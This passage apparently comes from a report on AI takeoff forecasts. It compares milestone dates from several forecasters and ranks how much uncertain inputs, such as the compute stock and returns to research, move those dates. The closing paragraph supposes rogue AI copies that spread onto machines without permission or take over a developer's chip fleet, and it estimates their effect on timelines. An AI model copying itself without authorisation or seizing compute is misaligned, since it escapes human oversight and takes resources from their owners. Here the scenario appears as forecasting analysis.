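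### Slower forecasts and different milestones

Other forecasters give much later dates, partly because they are predicting different milestones. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the median date for human-level AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

*My AI Opinions*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

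| Forecast | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Replaces the best human AI researchers | 2027 |
| ronbodkin, slower case | Beats top experts at virtually all tasks | February 2029 |
| METR | Can do 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
| *My AI Opinions* | Can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
| AI academics surveyed in 2023 | Human-level AI, by one definition | 2047 |
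| Same academics | Human-level AI, by another definition | 2116 |

Definitions can change a forecast a lot, as the academics' two dates show. But they don't explain the gap between the AI Futures Project and *My AI Opinions*. Lifland and colleagues give AI a 35% to 65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, while the post gives it only a 25% chance of reaching an easier milestone, doing 90% of knowledge-work jobs, by 2027. The two seem to disagree about how fast AI will improve. The academics' dates may be late partly because the survey took place three years before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

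Much of the wider disagreement is about what happens after AI can do AI research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR studied only the automation of AI research. Going from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts in every field might require data from medicine, law or engineering, which faster research inside a lab wouldn't supply. Tom Reed, whom ronbodkin quotes, thinks developers will get much of that data only by deploying AI throughout the economy. Anyone who already expected this bottleneck has little reason to change their mind because of METR's report.

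Tadepalli also thinks growth in compute for experiments is a likely cause of Anthropic's acceleration. If he is right, the pace depends on how fast the company can add chips, and the AI Futures Project has attributed too much of the acceleration to self-improvement. Naam also expects slower progress, because of how agents have performed on real research tasks at OpenAI.

Forecasters would still disagree on some points even if they all accepted the same inputs. *My AI Opinions* separates the date when AI could do most knowledge work from the date when it actually does half of it, and gives only even odds that the delay will be under ten years. *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that no threshold of ability marks a sudden change in AI's effects, because businesses need many other innovations before they can use it well. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University,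 takes a similar position in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), though he accepts that self-improving AI could eventually change this. Someone who measures takeoff by its economic effects could agree with the AI Futures Project about what will happen in laboratories in 2027 and still forecast a slow takeoff.

### Which unknowns matter most

An error in the stock of compute has a limited effect while compute is growing quickly. If a milestone requires a certain amount of compute, then

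shift in date (years) = ln(size of error) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

With threefold yearly growth, a twofold error gives

ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or 7.6 months

The shift is the same whether the milestone is two years away or ten. It is even smaller if the milestone depends on effective compute. At the 13-fold annual growth in Kwa's starting assumptions, a twofold error in the chip stock moves the date by about three months. If growth slowed to 25% a year, the same error would move it by about three years.

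An error in r, the returns to research, can change the shape of the curve. In the earlier example of fully automated research with a first doubling of six months, ten doublings take about 3 years if r is 1.2 and 10 years if it is 0.8. Twenty doublings take under 4 years if r is 1.2 and about 50 if it is 0.8. Shifting every forecast date by the same number of years would not correct the error, because it grows with the number of doublings.

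The next table ranks the unknowns roughly by how far they move a forecast. Three rows come from published model runs or Davidson's simple sum, and the rest are calculated from figures given earlier in this report.

| Unknown | Change in the input | Approximate shift in the date |
|---|---|---|
| Whether longer tasks get easier to master, in the AI Futures Model | Across the range METR considered | 21 years |
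| Gap in effective compute, in Davidson's simple version | 10-fold to 100-million-fold | 14 years |
| Returns to research (r) | 1.2 to 0.8, for ten doublings | 7 years |
| How quickly better AI automates research, in METR's model | Fastest to slowest | 5 years |
| Number of copies that existing chips could run | 100-fold, with 4.6-fold yearly growth | 3 years |
| How fast AI learns to judge real value, in ronbodkin's variant | 3 to 0.5 standard deviations a year | 20 months |
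| Stock of compute | Twofold, with threefold yearly growth | under 8 months |

This ranking is only rough, because the ranges aren't equally likely and the milestones differ. Davidson treated a 100-million-fold gap as an extreme case, whereas values of r on both sides of 1 are common in the literature. The row for copies also overstates their effect on research, since a hundred times as many copies wouldn't make research a hundred times as fast. But the effects at the top and bottom of the table differ so much that better estimates of the chip stock would do little to settle the timing of takeoff. Kwa reaches a similar conclusion from his own model, in which he thinks the main uncertainties are how to measure algorithmic progress and how gains in effective compute translate into the automation of real tasks.

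Self-spreading copies don't appear in the table because none of the four main models here (Davidson's, the AI Futures Project's, ronbodkin's and METR's) has a term for models that copy themselves onto machines without permission. All four assign compute to developers or the wider economy. The omission probably changes their dates little. If rogue copies had 1% as much compute as a developer and somehow did research as productively, they would bring a milestone forward by about three days under threefold growth. Copies that took a tenth of a developer's chips from its research would delay the milestone by about five weeks. Copies that took over most of a developer's fleet could have a much larger effect, which none of the four models could capture.
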